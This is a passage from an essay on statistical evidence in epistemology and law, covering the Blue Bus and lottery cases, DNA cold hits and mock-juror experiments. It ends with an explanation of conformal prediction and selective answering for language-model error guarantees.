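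Other explanations appeal to fairness. David Wasserman argued in 1991 that treating a spectator as a typical member of the crowd ignores his capacity to act differently from the people around him. This objection fits Gatecrasher better than Blue Bus, because the bus company chose how many buses to run, and using that number against it does not clearly disrespect its autonomy.

Alexander Nunn argues from due process that convicting even one prisoner in the yard on the statistic alone is unjust. He reasons that prosecutors could use the same statistic to convict every prisoner, and that convicting them all would be unjust because one is innocent. Krauss finds it odd that the fairness of one person's trial should depend on what might happen at someone else's. Nunn accepts that his argument does not apply to Blue Bus, because a policy of blaming the company could, by extraordinary luck, be right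 every time.

Civil courts could also avoid overpayment without rejecting the statistics by making damages proportional to the probability of liability, as Krauss suggests. If rodeo tickets cost $1, the organisers could collect 50.1 cents from each of the 1,000 spectators, which adds up to the $501 they are owed. The spectators as a group would not overpay, but the 499 who bought tickets would each still pay 50.1 cents they did not owe.

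### Whether the evidence is specific enough

Di Bello, in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, argues that the problem is a mismatch between the evidence and the accusation. His main example is a version of Prisoners set in a factory, where 99 of 100 identically dressed workers kill a guard. A poor video recording shows some of them holding him and others punching him, but not who did what. The police arrest a worker at random, and the prosecutor can show a 99% chance that he took part "by doing something or other". But prosecutors normally have to prove a story of what the defendant did, when and how. The probability that this worker held the guard and then punched him several times is much lower than 99%.

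This is close to Schauer's objection, but Di Bello goes further by separating two ways evidence can be specific. The factory figures are about a particular event but do not distinguish one worker from another. In a second example, the figures distinguish between people but not between events. Someone has stolen an expensive dress, and the only suspects are two customers, Feira and Viara. Studies show that people with Feira's history and personality steal on 99 out of 100 unsupervised visits to a shop, and people like Viara on one out of 100. The studies single out Feira, but they apply equally to this visit and any other. Di Bello thinks this explains why many people would be uneasy about convicting Feira.

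He does not object to statistics as such. If a hospital assigned patients and shifts at random and a nurse's patients died unusually often, the figures could support a charge of exposing patients to a heightened risk, though not of killing a particular patient. Eyewitness testimony that the defendant was running near a robbery is individualised, but still not specific enough to convict him of the robbery.

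The hardest cases for Di Bello are those where the missing details do not seem to matter. The prosecutor's story is that Joel took this television from this shop during the riot without paying, which is fairly specific and 99% likely. Di Bello could say that the story leaves out how and when Joel took the set, but courts do not usually require such details to convict someone of theft. He allows that the required detail varies from case to case and depends partly on what the parties dispute. That is realistic, but it makes it harder to predict which cases his account excludes.

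Di Bello also considers a futuristic example in which a system based on hundreds of correlations predicts that Mark Ito will rob a certain bank at a certain minute, and describes how. Such predictions have been right 99.99999% of the time. If a robbery then takes place exactly as predicted, Di Bello sees no compelling reason not to convict Ito on the statistics alone, a conclusion many people would reject. On his account the prediction is specific enough, even though it would have been the same if someone else had robbed the bank.

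### What courts do with statistics

Krauss thinks courts have decided many cases on statistics alone, though philosophers often write as if they never do. Some of his best examples concern harmful products, such as DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women between the 1940s and 1970s to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of their daughters, who decades later could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed such a plaintiff to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market.

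The British asbestos cases, which Ross discusses, have a similar structure. Mesothelioma is a cancer caused by asbestos, and doctors at the time thought a single fibre might be enough to cause it. Many victims had worked for several negligent employers, so they could not show which one had exposed them to the fatal fibre. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that a victim could recover from an employer that had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham thought this might be unjust to some employers, but that leaving the victims without compensation would be much worse.

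Ross argues that market-share liability comes close to making each company pay for the harm it caused. If 100 women each suffer losses of $1 million and one company made 65% of the pills, that company will pay about $65 million, roughly the losses of the women who took its pills. If courts dismissed all the claims because nobody could identify the manufacturer, the women would bear the whole loss instead of the negligent companies. A court cannot suspend judgment, because dismissing a claim is a decision in the company's favour. Krauss notes that, in an article on rehabilitating statistical evidence, Ross also uses this inability to suspend judgment to argue that scholars should be less hostile to statistics in court.

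These cases show that courts may sometimes impose liability on statistical grounds, but not that the statistics proved who caused the harm. In *Sindell* the court changed the rule so that the plaintiff did not have to prove which company had made the pills her mother took, and it did not find that any particular company had made them. The asbestos decisions likewise made an exception to the usual requirement of proving causation.

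Employment cases are not clear counterexamples either. American courts let workers use figures about an employer's hiring to prove discrimination, but these figures can pass Thomson's causal test, since an intention to discriminate would help explain them. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court let workers at a meat-processing plant use average times to show how long they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. There, too, those averages came from observing the activity in dispute.

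Allen and Smiciklas argue that American law has no general aversion to statistics and that even naked statistics can be enough for a verdict if they are reliable. They say *Smith v. Rapid Transit* had almost no influence on later decisions. They also point out that in 2014 the Massachusetts court that decided *Smith* called fingerprint identification "necessarily probabilistic" and still held that fingerprints were enough for a jury to convict.

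Two of their criminal examples trouble philosophers more than the compensation cases do. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a jury could infer that heroin found in the country had been smuggled in, because the vast majority of heroin there was imported. Appeals courts have also upheld mail-fraud convictions when the only proof of mailing was an office's normal practice. In a 1991 case of this kind, the witness admitted that the office might not have followed the practice every time. In both examples, the jury could use a generalisation to find an element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

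The mail-fraud cases may not involve naked statistical evidence, since a departure from office routine would usually have some explanation. This argument is harder to make about the heroin in *Turner*. A packet from a domestic laboratory would be unusual, but its origin would not call for any more explanation than that of a packet from abroad. *Turner* is therefore a real counterexample to the claim that courts always require more than frequencies.

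It does not follow that a court would find against Blue Bus or convict Joel, and Krauss allows that courts might well reject the statistics in the standard philosophical cases. Reliability does not explain why they would. If reliability means that the figures are accurate, the figure of 99 stolen televisions out of 100 is perfectly reliable. If it means that a verdict based on the evidence will probably be correct, Joel's conviction would be more reliable than many convictions that rest on eyewitnesses. Allen and Smiciklas have a good case that there is no general legal rule against statistics, but they have not explained away the intuition about Joel.

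### Whether more statistics can make up for one

Ross challenges the orthodox view in a different way. He starts with a version of Blue Bus in which the company runs 75% of the buses on the route. He then supposes that investigators find tyre marks from a brand fitted to 90% of Blue buses and 5% of Red ones, and a hubcap of a type used on 96% of Blue buses and 2% of Red ones. Ross thinks it would be hard to deny the victim compensation in this case, although all the evidence is still statistical.

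We can combine the figures easily if we assume that a bus's tyres and hubcaps are independent within each company. The initial odds that the bus was Blue are 3 to 1. The tyre marks are 18 times as likely if it was Blue (0.90/0.05), which raises the odds to 54 to 1. The hubcap is 48 times as likely if it was Blue (0.96/0.02), which raises the odds to 2,592 to 1. The probability that a Blue Bus caused the accident is then about 0.9996.

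Anyone who thinks that the size of a lottery is irrelevant cannot say that the high probability makes the difference. Dividing the odds among several sources does not seem to help either. The chance of winning three 100-ticket lotteries in a row is one in a million, the same as Ana's chance of winning hers. If she cannot know that her ticket lost, it would be strange if someone could know from the odds that she had not won all three. Ross concludes that theories modelled on lotteries have trouble explaining why several statistics should succeed where one fails.

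But the tyre marks and the hubcap differ from extra lotteries because the bus left them behind. A Red bus would have had only a 0.05 × 0.02 chance, or one in 1,000, of leaving both kinds of trace. Ross says that the evidence would have been the same if a Red Bus had caused the accident. That is true of the market share, but on his own figures it is very unlikely to be true of the traces. A belief based on the traces is therefore sensitive in Enoch and colleagues' sense. Thomson can also accept this evidence, because Blue Bus's ownership of the bus would help to explain why it had those tyres.

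Ross's example therefore does not refute the causal and sensitivity accounts, but it does show that "statistical" is a poor name for the problem with the original case. A court needs percentages to interpret the tyre marks, but the accident produced the marks themselves. To test his claim about accumulation properly, we would need to add more facts like the market share, such as Blue's share of night services or of buses with tired drivers. These could also make the probability very high, but it is much less clear that people would then be happy to hold the company liable.

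### Cold-hit DNA convictions

A cold hit occurs when police with no suspect search a database for a DNA profile from the crime scene and find a match. In the relevant cases, the match is the only evidence of who committed the crime. Defendants have argued that such a match only places them in a class of possible suspects. According to the legal scholar Andrea Roth, whom Krauss cites, American appeal courts have uniformly rejected this argument. Allen and Smiciklas list decisions from Tennessee, Texas, Wyoming, Missouri and New York, and note that the Irish Supreme Court upheld a conviction of this kind in 2017. They add that some other jurisdictions do not allow convictions when DNA is the only evidence of identity.

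Roth explains the American decisions by saying that the probabilities are so high that judges treat them as certainties. That may describe how judges think, but the numbers are easy to misread. In the Irish case, Ross reports, an expert estimated the chance that a random unrelated person would share the profile at one in a thousand million. This is not the probability that the defendant is innocent. Suppose the culprit could have been any of five million people, each equally likely before the search. We would expect 0.005 coincidental matches among the others, so the probability that the matching man left the sample is 1/(1 + 0.005), or about 99.5%. If the chance of a random match were one in ten million, we would expect 0.5 coincidental matches, and the probability would be only about 67%.

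So a cold hit can leave more doubt than there is about Joel or a prisoner in the yard, even before we consider laboratory errors and relatives. If people are still more willing to convict on the DNA, the reason cannot simply be that guilt is more probable. They may misunderstand the numbers, or the match may be a different kind of evidence.

David Enoch and Talia Fisher argue for the second possibility. They think a jury infers that the defendant left the sample because this best explains the DNA match, rather than inferring guilt from his membership of a group in which most people are guilty. Krauss calls this a promising way for critics of statistical verdicts to accept DNA evidence. It also agrees with Thomson's test, because the defendant leaving the sample would explain why the profiles match. The jury uses the frequency of the profile to judge how seriously to take coincidence as a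 rival explanation.

The incentive argument gives the same result. Someone deciding whether to commit a crime expects his DNA to be at the scene only if he commits it, so a rule that allows DNA convictions gives him a reason not to. Nunn's due process argument does not apply, because there is no group in which convicting everyone on the same evidence would guarantee a wrongful conviction.

Di Bello accepts a cold-hit conviction if the traces at the scene show what the culprit did and the match only has to show who left them. If the defendant could have left the traces innocently, the match proves little. Allen and Smiciklas describe a 2010 decision that illustrates this. A man's former partner had been murdered, and the police found a drop of her blood on his shoe. Nobody doubted that the blood was hers, but the two had lived together for a long time and nothing showed when it had got there,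 so the court held that the evidence was insufficient.

Accounts that require knowledge in a demanding sense have the most trouble with cold hits. Smith's original normic condition rules out convictions based on them, because a coincidental match would need no special explanation. He recognises that this could be a reason to criticise the convictions or to doubt his standard. Krauss notes that Moss discusses DNA but does not quite say when, if ever, it is enough for probabilistic knowledge. These problems count against the accounts, but not decisively, since courts could be wrong to allow the convictions.

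### Which explanations apply outside court

| Explanation | Market share in Blue Bus | Cold-hit DNA match | Does it apply to assertion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Insufficient | Can be sufficient | Yes, if knowledge requires the connection |
| Moss's knowledge account | Insufficient only with the rule of consideration | Unclear | The demand for knowledge does; the moral rule usually does not |
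| Outright belief | Insufficient if the court has to blame someone | Unclear | Only if assertion requires belief |
| Incentives | Disputed | Can be sufficient | No |
| Due process | No objection | No objection | No |
| Specificity | Tentatively more acceptable than in a criminal case | Sufficient if the traces show what happened | No |

The incentive, due process and specificity accounts depend on what courts do to people, so they cannot explain why it would be improper for Ben to tell Ana that her ticket lost. He does not punish anybody, weaken anyone's reason to obey the law or make an accusation that needs more detail. Thomson's account can apply to his remark because it concerns the relation between a fact and the evidence for it, and that relation is the same inside and outside court.

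The arguments for statistical verdicts are also limited in this way. A woman with cancer may deserve compensation from a company that probably did not make her mother's pills, but that is no reason to say the company made them.

Ross mentions the suggestion that a verdict is itself a kind of assertion, in which case the knowledge norm of assertion would apply directly to courts. This is plausible for a criminal conviction, where the court tells the public that the defendant did something, but much less so for market-share liability, where the court orders several companies to pay without saying which of them caused the harm. DNA convictions are therefore the most useful legal evidence about assertion. If jurors can know from a cold hit who left a sample, then evidence whose strength depends on a population frequency can sometimes support a flat statement about an individual. However, the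 individual must have helped to produce the evidence, and neither Ana's ticket nor the bus that hit Mrs Brown had any influence on the odds.

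## Experiments on judgments about tickets and buses

Philosophers often say that most people share their judgments about tickets and buses. Hawthorne takes it as a datum that people are inclined to deny knowing lottery propositions, and he cites the motto of the New York State lottery, "Hey, you never know." Ross says that psychologists have confirmed the usual judgment about cases like Blue Bus. Experiments largely support these claims, but the results are hard to reconcile with most explanations of those judgments.

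### Whether Ellen knows that her ticket lost

Turri and Friedman (2013), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, ran five online experiments with paid participants. Each person read a short story, said whether a character "knows" or "only believes" something, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Turri and Friedman counted the rating as positive for "knows" and negative for "only believes", so scores ranged from −10 to +10.

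In the simplest story, Lois turns down a lottery ticket at a grocery store because she doesn't want to buy a losing one, and the ticket is a loser. Only 9% of 45 people said she knew it was a loser, and the mean score was −7.36. But the story doesn't include the odds, so it is a poor test of cases like Ana's.

The second experiment is a better test. Its 143 participants each read one of three stories about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her ticket lost. In one, she has missed the news but remembers that a ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and 20% said she knew it had lost (mean score −5.7). In another, a newscaster has read out a different winning number, and 80% said she knew (+5.78). In the third, she hears the news but also remembers that a newscaster has a one-in-ten-million chance of misreporting the number, and 66% said she knew (+2.73). These results agree with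 DeRose's judgments about the lottery ticket and the basketball score.

They also count against two simple explanations of why people deny knowledge. The first is that people think the belief is unjustified, but 80% said that Lois was justified, and in a later experiment 98% said the same of Ellen when she had only the odds. The second is that people deny knowledge whenever they recognise a chance of error. In the third story, 90% agreed that there was some chance that Ellen's ticket had won, about the same as the 88% who agreed when she had only the odds. Among people who accepted this chance, 63% of those who read either news story said that she knew, compared with 14% of those who read the odds story.

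Turri and Friedman also tested a proposal by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that resembles Thomson's causal test. Harman proposed that people deny knowledge when a statistical inference has no explanatory connection with the fact. In a new story, Ellen learns from a special report that the mafia has rigged the lottery, leaving anyone outside the mafia a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. The rigging would help to explain why she lost, but only 14% of participants said she knew she had lost. This was not significantly different from the 27% who said so for a fair lottery with the same odds. For an ordinary news report, 89% said she knew.

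Sensitivity fits this pattern better than a causal connection does, because the report about the mafia, like the odds, would have been the same if Ellen had won.

The last two experiments are harder to explain by sensitivity. Stan, a statistician, gives his neighbour Abigail a ten-dollar bill and remarks on its serial number. One group read that the number was 99.999999% certain to lose if she played it in that week's lottery, and the other that it was equally certain not to be Barack Obama's mobile number. Abigail then says flatly that the number will not win, or is not Obama's. Her belief is insensitive in both versions, but the 242 participants attributed knowledge to her in 50% of their answers to the lottery version and 63% of their answers to the phone version. In a follow-up with 200 people, Stan said only that the number was as likely to be Brad Pitt's phone number as to win the lottery,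 and the figures fell to 35% and 49%.

Turri and Friedman suggest that denying knowledge about lotteries is partly a stock response, which slogans like Hawthorne's example encourage and the phone stories do not prompt. This may explain part of the difference, but both results only just reached statistical significance on one-tailed tests. A stock response also does not explain why so many more people credited Abigail than Ellen with knowledge about a lottery. One possible reason is that Abigail relies on what a statistician told her, so her belief looks more like one based on testimony.

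These answers are awkward for DeRose, who also denies knowledge in his case of the phone book with the odd letter. If people judged that case as they judged the one about Obama's phone number, many would disagree with him.

### Whether longer odds make a difference

Williamson's argument depends on the claim that adding tickets never gives the holder of one ticket knowledge. In *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017) tested whether other people agree. They recruited 500 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept 437 after excluding unsuitable responses.

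In one of their two surveys, 168 people read about Harry, who correctly believes that his lottery ticket has lost because of the odds. They answered yes or no to whether he was justified and whether he knew that it had lost, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The prize was always $100,000. When the chance of winning was 1 in 10,000, 14% said that Harry knew. The figure was 16% at 1 in 14 million, and 17% at both 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>.

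With about 80 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Still, the result strongly supports Williamson's claim as a description of people's judgments. It also surprised Ebert and Smith, whose students had seemed to change their minds when the odds became extreme.

Judgments about justification did change, with 82% thinking Harry was justified at 1 in 10,000 and 97% at 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>. These judgments conflict with Smith's own normic account, under which the odds of a fair lottery never justify the belief that a ticket lost. Philosophers with similar views have suggested that people confuse this belief with the belief that the ticket *very probably* lost.

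The other survey, with 269 people, tested that suggestion. Some participants first considered whether Harry was justified in believing that a ticket had very probably lost, and then whether Jennifer, who shared the ticket, was justified in believing that it had lost. Of these participants, 82% said that Jennifer was justified, compared with 84% of those who had not seen the first question. Prompting people to distinguish the two beliefs made no detectable difference, so Smith needs another explanation of why most people disagree with him.

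Ebert and colleagues also asked about a rigged lottery, and 24% said that Harry knew he had lost, a significant increase. Turri and Friedman found no significant increase, but a 2015 study by Friedman and Turri found a rise from 14% to 35%. The wording of the stories may explain the disagreement, but in all three studies most people still denied that the character knew.

Surveys cannot settle who is right about Ana. The minority who credit Harry with knowledge agree with Reed and Baumann, and the majority's disagreement does not show that Reed's and Baumann's arguments fail. The surveys matter more for philosophers who claim to explain what people ordinarily say. In the lottery argument, the surveys support only the premise that the speaker lacks knowledge, because neither set of studies tested whether people think that Ellen or Harry should not *say* that the ticket lost.

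### The Wells effect

In a 1992 study, the psychologist Gary Wells found a similar gap between probability and judgment among mock jurors, who read about an invented case and gave a verdict. In the case, a swerving bus kills Mrs Prob's dog on a road that only Blue Bus and Grey Bus use. Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind, sues Blue Bus. The mock jurors were to decide by the preponderance of the evidence, the American term for the balance of probabilities.

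One group learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Another heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away, who had recorded a blue bus shortly before the accident. The attendant's records were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a Blue Bus killed the dog at about 80% on average, but 8% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67% of the second.

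Niedermeier's *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (1999) describes another of Wells's comparisons. In one version, an official testified that tyre tracks on the dog matched eight of Blue Bus's ten buses and two of Grey Bus's ten. In the other, he had used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time, and he testified that he believed a Blue Bus was responsible. Again both groups gave probabilities near 80%, but fewer than 20% found the company liable in the first version, compared with nearly 70% in the second.

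These results contradict a common model of how jurors decide, in which jurors revise a probability with each piece of evidence and find against the defendant if the final probability is above a threshold. Wells's groups had the same instructions and gave similar probabilities, so under this model they should have returned similar verdicts.

In the tyre-track case, the tracks pass Thomson's causal test, and a belief based on them is fairly sensitive, because only two of the ten grey buses could have left them. Yet most jurors were almost as unwilling to rely on the tracks as on Blue Bus's share of the traffic, which shows that they were not simply applying one of the philosophers' distinctions. Ross is right that the traffic version confirms the usual judgment about Blue Bus, but the tyre-track version suggests that people are reluctant to rely on some individualised evidence too.

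Wells attributed the difference to what he called fact-to-evidence reasoning, in which jurors suppose that the defendant was not responsible and consider whether the evidence could still be true. If a Grey Bus killed the dog, the tracks could still match eight blue buses and two grey ones, but the official's belief that a Blue Bus did it would be false. On this account, only evidence like the official's belief has much influence on the verdict. This reasoning differs from sensitivity because jurors ask whether the testimony would still be true, not whether the witness would still have given it.

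### The ease of imagining another culprit

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, who named the Wells effect, found more consistent support for a different explanation in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999). They argued that jurors are reluctant to find against a defendant when they can easily imagine how somebody else could have been responsible. In the tyre-track case, two grey buses have the right tyres, so jurors can easily imagine that one of them was responsible. When the evidence is an official's 80% reliable belief, jurors have no similar story about how he could be wrong.

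To test this, they compared the original tyre-track evidence with a partial match to one bus from each company, which gave an 80% chance that the blue one was responsible. Jurors in the partial-match case found it harder to imagine a Grey Bus killing the dog, and 47% of them held Blue Bus liable, compared with 25% in the original case. In another experiment, the defence lawyer asked whether a second bus could have driven over the scene and covered the first bus's tracks. The official said this was possible but there was no sign of it. Jurors who read this exchange were much less willing to find the company liable. Wells's account does not obviously predict this effect, because the official's conclusion would be false in either version if a Grey Bus was responsible.

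*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes two other explanations that Niedermeier and colleagues rejected. Jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so they were not simply deferring to another person. It also made no significant difference whether a witness stated a conclusion.

| Study | Evidence | Mean probability of responsibility | Found the company liable |
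|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Blue Bus has 80% of traffic | About 80% | 8% |
| Wells | Weigh-station record, 80% reliable | About 80% | 67% |
| Wells | Tracks match eight blue buses, two grey | Near 80% | Under 20% |
| Wells | Official's belief, 80% reliable test | Near 80% | Nearly 70% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks match eight blue buses, two grey | About 80% | 25% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Partial match to one bus from each company | About 80% | 47% |
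| Niedermeier, 30 students | Tracks match eight blue buses, two grey | About 74% | 21% |
| Niedermeier, 30 students | Partial match to one bus from each company | 83% | 64% |
| Niedermeier, 60 students | Tracks match eight blue buses, two grey | 76% | 14% |
| Niedermeier, 60 students | Partial match to one bus from each company | 72% | 52% |
| Tripp | Tracks match 80% of blue buses, 20% of grey | 77% | 36% |
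| Tripp | Weigh-station record, 80% reliable | 69% | 59% |

Across the four further experiments in Niedermeier's dissertation, students who found it easier to imagine another culprit were less likely to hold the defendant liable, with a moderate combined correlation of about 0.35. But the students rated ease after giving their verdicts, so some may have found another culprit easy to imagine because they had already decided in the defendant's favour. Niedermeier doubts this, partly because taking the ratings into account halved the effect of the evidence on verdicts in one experiment.

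Two of his other results are hard to explain by ease of imagination. In the experiment with 60 students, the two kinds of evidence produced very different verdicts, but there was no significant difference in how easy the students found it to imagine another culprit. In an experiment about cabs, 95 of the 100 cabs that matched the tracks belonged to the defendant, and the other five belonged either to one rival or to five. The number of rivals affected the ratings of how easy it was to imagine another culprit, but not the verdicts. The partial-match case also includes the official's conclusion that a Blue Bus killed the dog, so Wells's account predicts more liability verdicts there too. Ease of imagination probably matters, but these experiments do not show that it explains the whole effect.

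### Influences other than probability

Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, replicated the Wells effect and concluded that probability is only one of several influences on a verdict. Their five experiments gave the following results:

- The original comparison again produced equal probabilities but different verdicts.
- Evidence for one company's responsibility and equally informative evidence against the other's had different effects on both probabilities and verdicts.
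- A witness whose testimony had no evidential value changed verdicts without changing the probability that Blue Bus was responsible.
- A base rate and a witness's reliability led to very similar probabilities but radically different verdicts.
- Making the evidence more or less informative changed both measures, and the change in probability helped to explain the change in verdicts.

No account of legal proof implies that the worthless witness should have made a difference, so jurors' reactions are not a safe guide to which evidence is adequate. In three of the experiments, the researchers also asked whether it was unfair to blame Blue Bus without proof of its direct involvement. People who agreed were much more likely to find for Blue Bus. This suggests that some jurors object morally to relying on what is merely likely, as Wasserman's fairness argument would lead us to expect.

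Some jurors may also misunderstand the standard of proof. Tripp told 152 psychology students that a preponderance meant more than 50% of the evidence, and a quarter answered incorrectly when she immediately asked them what it meant. She excluded them and others who failed a memory task, which left 92. Where the evidence was 80% reliable, the remaining students who read about tyre tracks gave a higher average probability than those who read about the weigh-station record, but found the company liable less often. Misunderstanding the standard therefore cannot explain the whole effect, although her groups were small.

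Psychologists disagree less than philosophers about whether jurors are making a mistake. Niedermeier calls their reasoning inherently flawed, and Tripp calls the effect a grave error. They are right if the standard is a probability above 50%. But if a court should require something besides probability, some jurors may be responding to a real weakness in the evidence, even if inconsistently. The experiments also leave out much of a trial. Students read a page about a dog's death and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, discuss the case and know their verdict will affect somebody.

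### Verdicts at higher probabilities

Mock jurors are reluctant to rely on statistics, but some do. Ebert and colleagues report a 1996 study by Wright and others in which 30% found a defendant liable when the statistical evidence made liability 80% likely, and 63% did so when it was 99.9% likely. Ebert and colleagues suggest that verdicts may be more like judgments about justification than judgments about knowledge, since only judgments about justification became more favourable as the odds lengthened.

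If so, people who deny that Ana knows her ticket lost could consistently accept a verdict based on sufficiently strong statistics. But the studies cover different ranges of probability, which weakens the comparison. Wright's highest probability was 99.9%, while the lowest in the survey about Harry was 99.99%. Ebert and colleagues say they should also have tried a small lottery, with perhaps a one-in-five chance of winning. Without such a test, we cannot tell whether knowledge judgments would also change between 80% and 99.9%.

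Liability verdicts may not increase steadily either. In Niedermeier's cab experiment, 95% of the matching cabs belonged to the defendant, and students on average thought it 86% to 91% likely that the defendant was responsible. Only 24% to 36% found it liable, about the same share as Wright found when the figure was 80%.

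## How conformal and selective methods guarantee an error rate

An error-rate guarantee for a question-answering system has to come from the system's record on past questions, with an allowance for luck in the choice of those questions. Nobody can work out how often the system will be wrong the way Ana can work out her chance of losing from the lottery's rules, or the way a court can count buses. One method, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Another, selective answering, returns a single answer or none, and the guarantee applies to the answers it returns.

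### Building a set of answers

Conformal prediction needs a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a question, according to some model. In the standard version, split conformal prediction, developers use one batch of past cases to train the model and choose the score, and a separate batch to calibrate it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

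1. Score the past cases. For each calibration question, compute the score of its correct answer. If the model gives every candidate answer a probability, the score can be 1 minus the probability of the correct one, so a high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest.
3. Pick the threshold. With *n* calibration cases and a target error rate of α, it is the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
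4. Form the answer set. For a new question, include every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 past cases and a 5% target, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, since 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. Suppose this score is 0.93. The set for a new question then contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.07. If the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.62, 1932 a probability of 0.21 and no other year more than 0.05, the set is {1931, 1932}.

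Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer, is at least 95% in this example, however bad the model is. A poor model often gives the true answer a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets large. If there are fewer than 19 calibration cases, the position in step 3 is higher than the number of scores, and the method can meet a 5% error target only by returning every possible answer.

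### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from a single population meet this condition.

Because the developers chose the score before looking at the calibration cases, the 999 calibration scores and the score of the new question's correct answer are exchangeable too. If all 1,000 scores are sorted and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions, so the probability that it is among the first 950 is 0.95.

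The threshold is the 950th smallest of the 999 calibration scores, which don't include the new score. If the new score is in one of the first 950 positions, at most 949 calibration scores are smaller, so it is below the threshold and the set includes the correct answer. If it is in one of the last 50 positions, at least 950 calibration scores are smaller, so it is above the threshold and the set omits the correct answer. Coverage is therefore exactly 95% when no scores are tied, and ties can only raise it.

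For other numbers, let *k* be the position in step 3. The same argument gives coverage of *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(*n* + 1).

The proof doesn't depend on what the question is about or how the model reached its answer. The new question is like a lottery ticket that is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places, 50 of which are bad.

### Returning one answer or none

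Someone who asks when a bridge opened may want a single year rather than a set of two. In selective answering, the system produces one answer with a confidence score and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

The confidence score can be the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. It can also be based on semantic entropy, a popular measure of uncertainty. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is low if most of the answers fall into one group.

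Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but how much depends on the model. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model got 43.9% of a set of English medical questions wrong when it answered all of them. The error rate fell to 30.8% when the model answered only the 60% it was most confident about, and to 9.8% when it answered only the top 20%. For another model, Jais, answering only the top 20% lowered the error rate on English questions from 63.1% to just 44.8%.

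These measurements don't guarantee an error rate, because a threshold may have done well on one sample of questions by luck. Developers therefore need a bound that allows for this.

### Certifying a single threshold

Suppose the developers fix a confidence threshold before they look at any calibration results, and the system then answers 299 of the calibration questions, all correctly. If its true selective risk at this threshold were *R*, and the questions were independent draws from one population, the probability of this result would be (1 − *R*)<sup>299</sup>. That is 0.0495 for an *R* of 1%, and lower for any higher *R*. Because this is below 5%, the developers can certify a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence, which they could not do with only 298 answers, even if all were correct.

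The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples with errors. If *e* of the *n* answers are wrong, the bound is the highest value of *R* at which the probability of *e* or fewer errors is still 5%. With a single error, the developers need a larger sample, of 473 answers, to certify the same 1%.

The developers do not know in advance how many calibration questions the system will answer. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, show that the bound holds for every number of answered questions *n*, because given *n*, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with error probability *R*. They state the result under exchangeability, but their proof uses independence, which is a slightly stronger assumption.

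Some researchers use a simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, where *n* is the number of answers tested and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. If all 299 answers tested are correct and δ is 5%, the formula can certify only that the risk is at most 7.1%. Whether a strict target is attainable can therefore depend on which bound is used.

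### Choosing among many thresholds

Developers usually want to test several thresholds to find the lowest one that meets the target, because it gives the highest answer rate. But each extra test makes it more likely that a threshold that misses the target will pass by luck. Suppose they try 20 thresholds, each with a true risk slightly above the 1% target. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. Because the tests use the same sample, the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

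The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of failure among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the number of error-free answers needed to certify a 1% risk rises from 299 to 597. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) applies this correction to 23 answering rules chosen independently of the calibration answers.

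Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids that drawback. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full allowance because the procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold it reaches passes. The chance of a wrong certification is therefore no higher than in a single test. Alternatively, developers can choose a threshold on one sample and test it once on fresh data.

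Dong and Shinnou's theorem includes the Bonferroni correction, but they drop it in their experiments. Their program tests every uncertainty score in the calibration sample at the uncorrected level and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, even if stricter ones have failed. They describe this as testing in a fixed order, but that method is justified only if testing stops at the first failure. Their results show how well the procedure worked on two datasets, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

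### What is random in each guarantee

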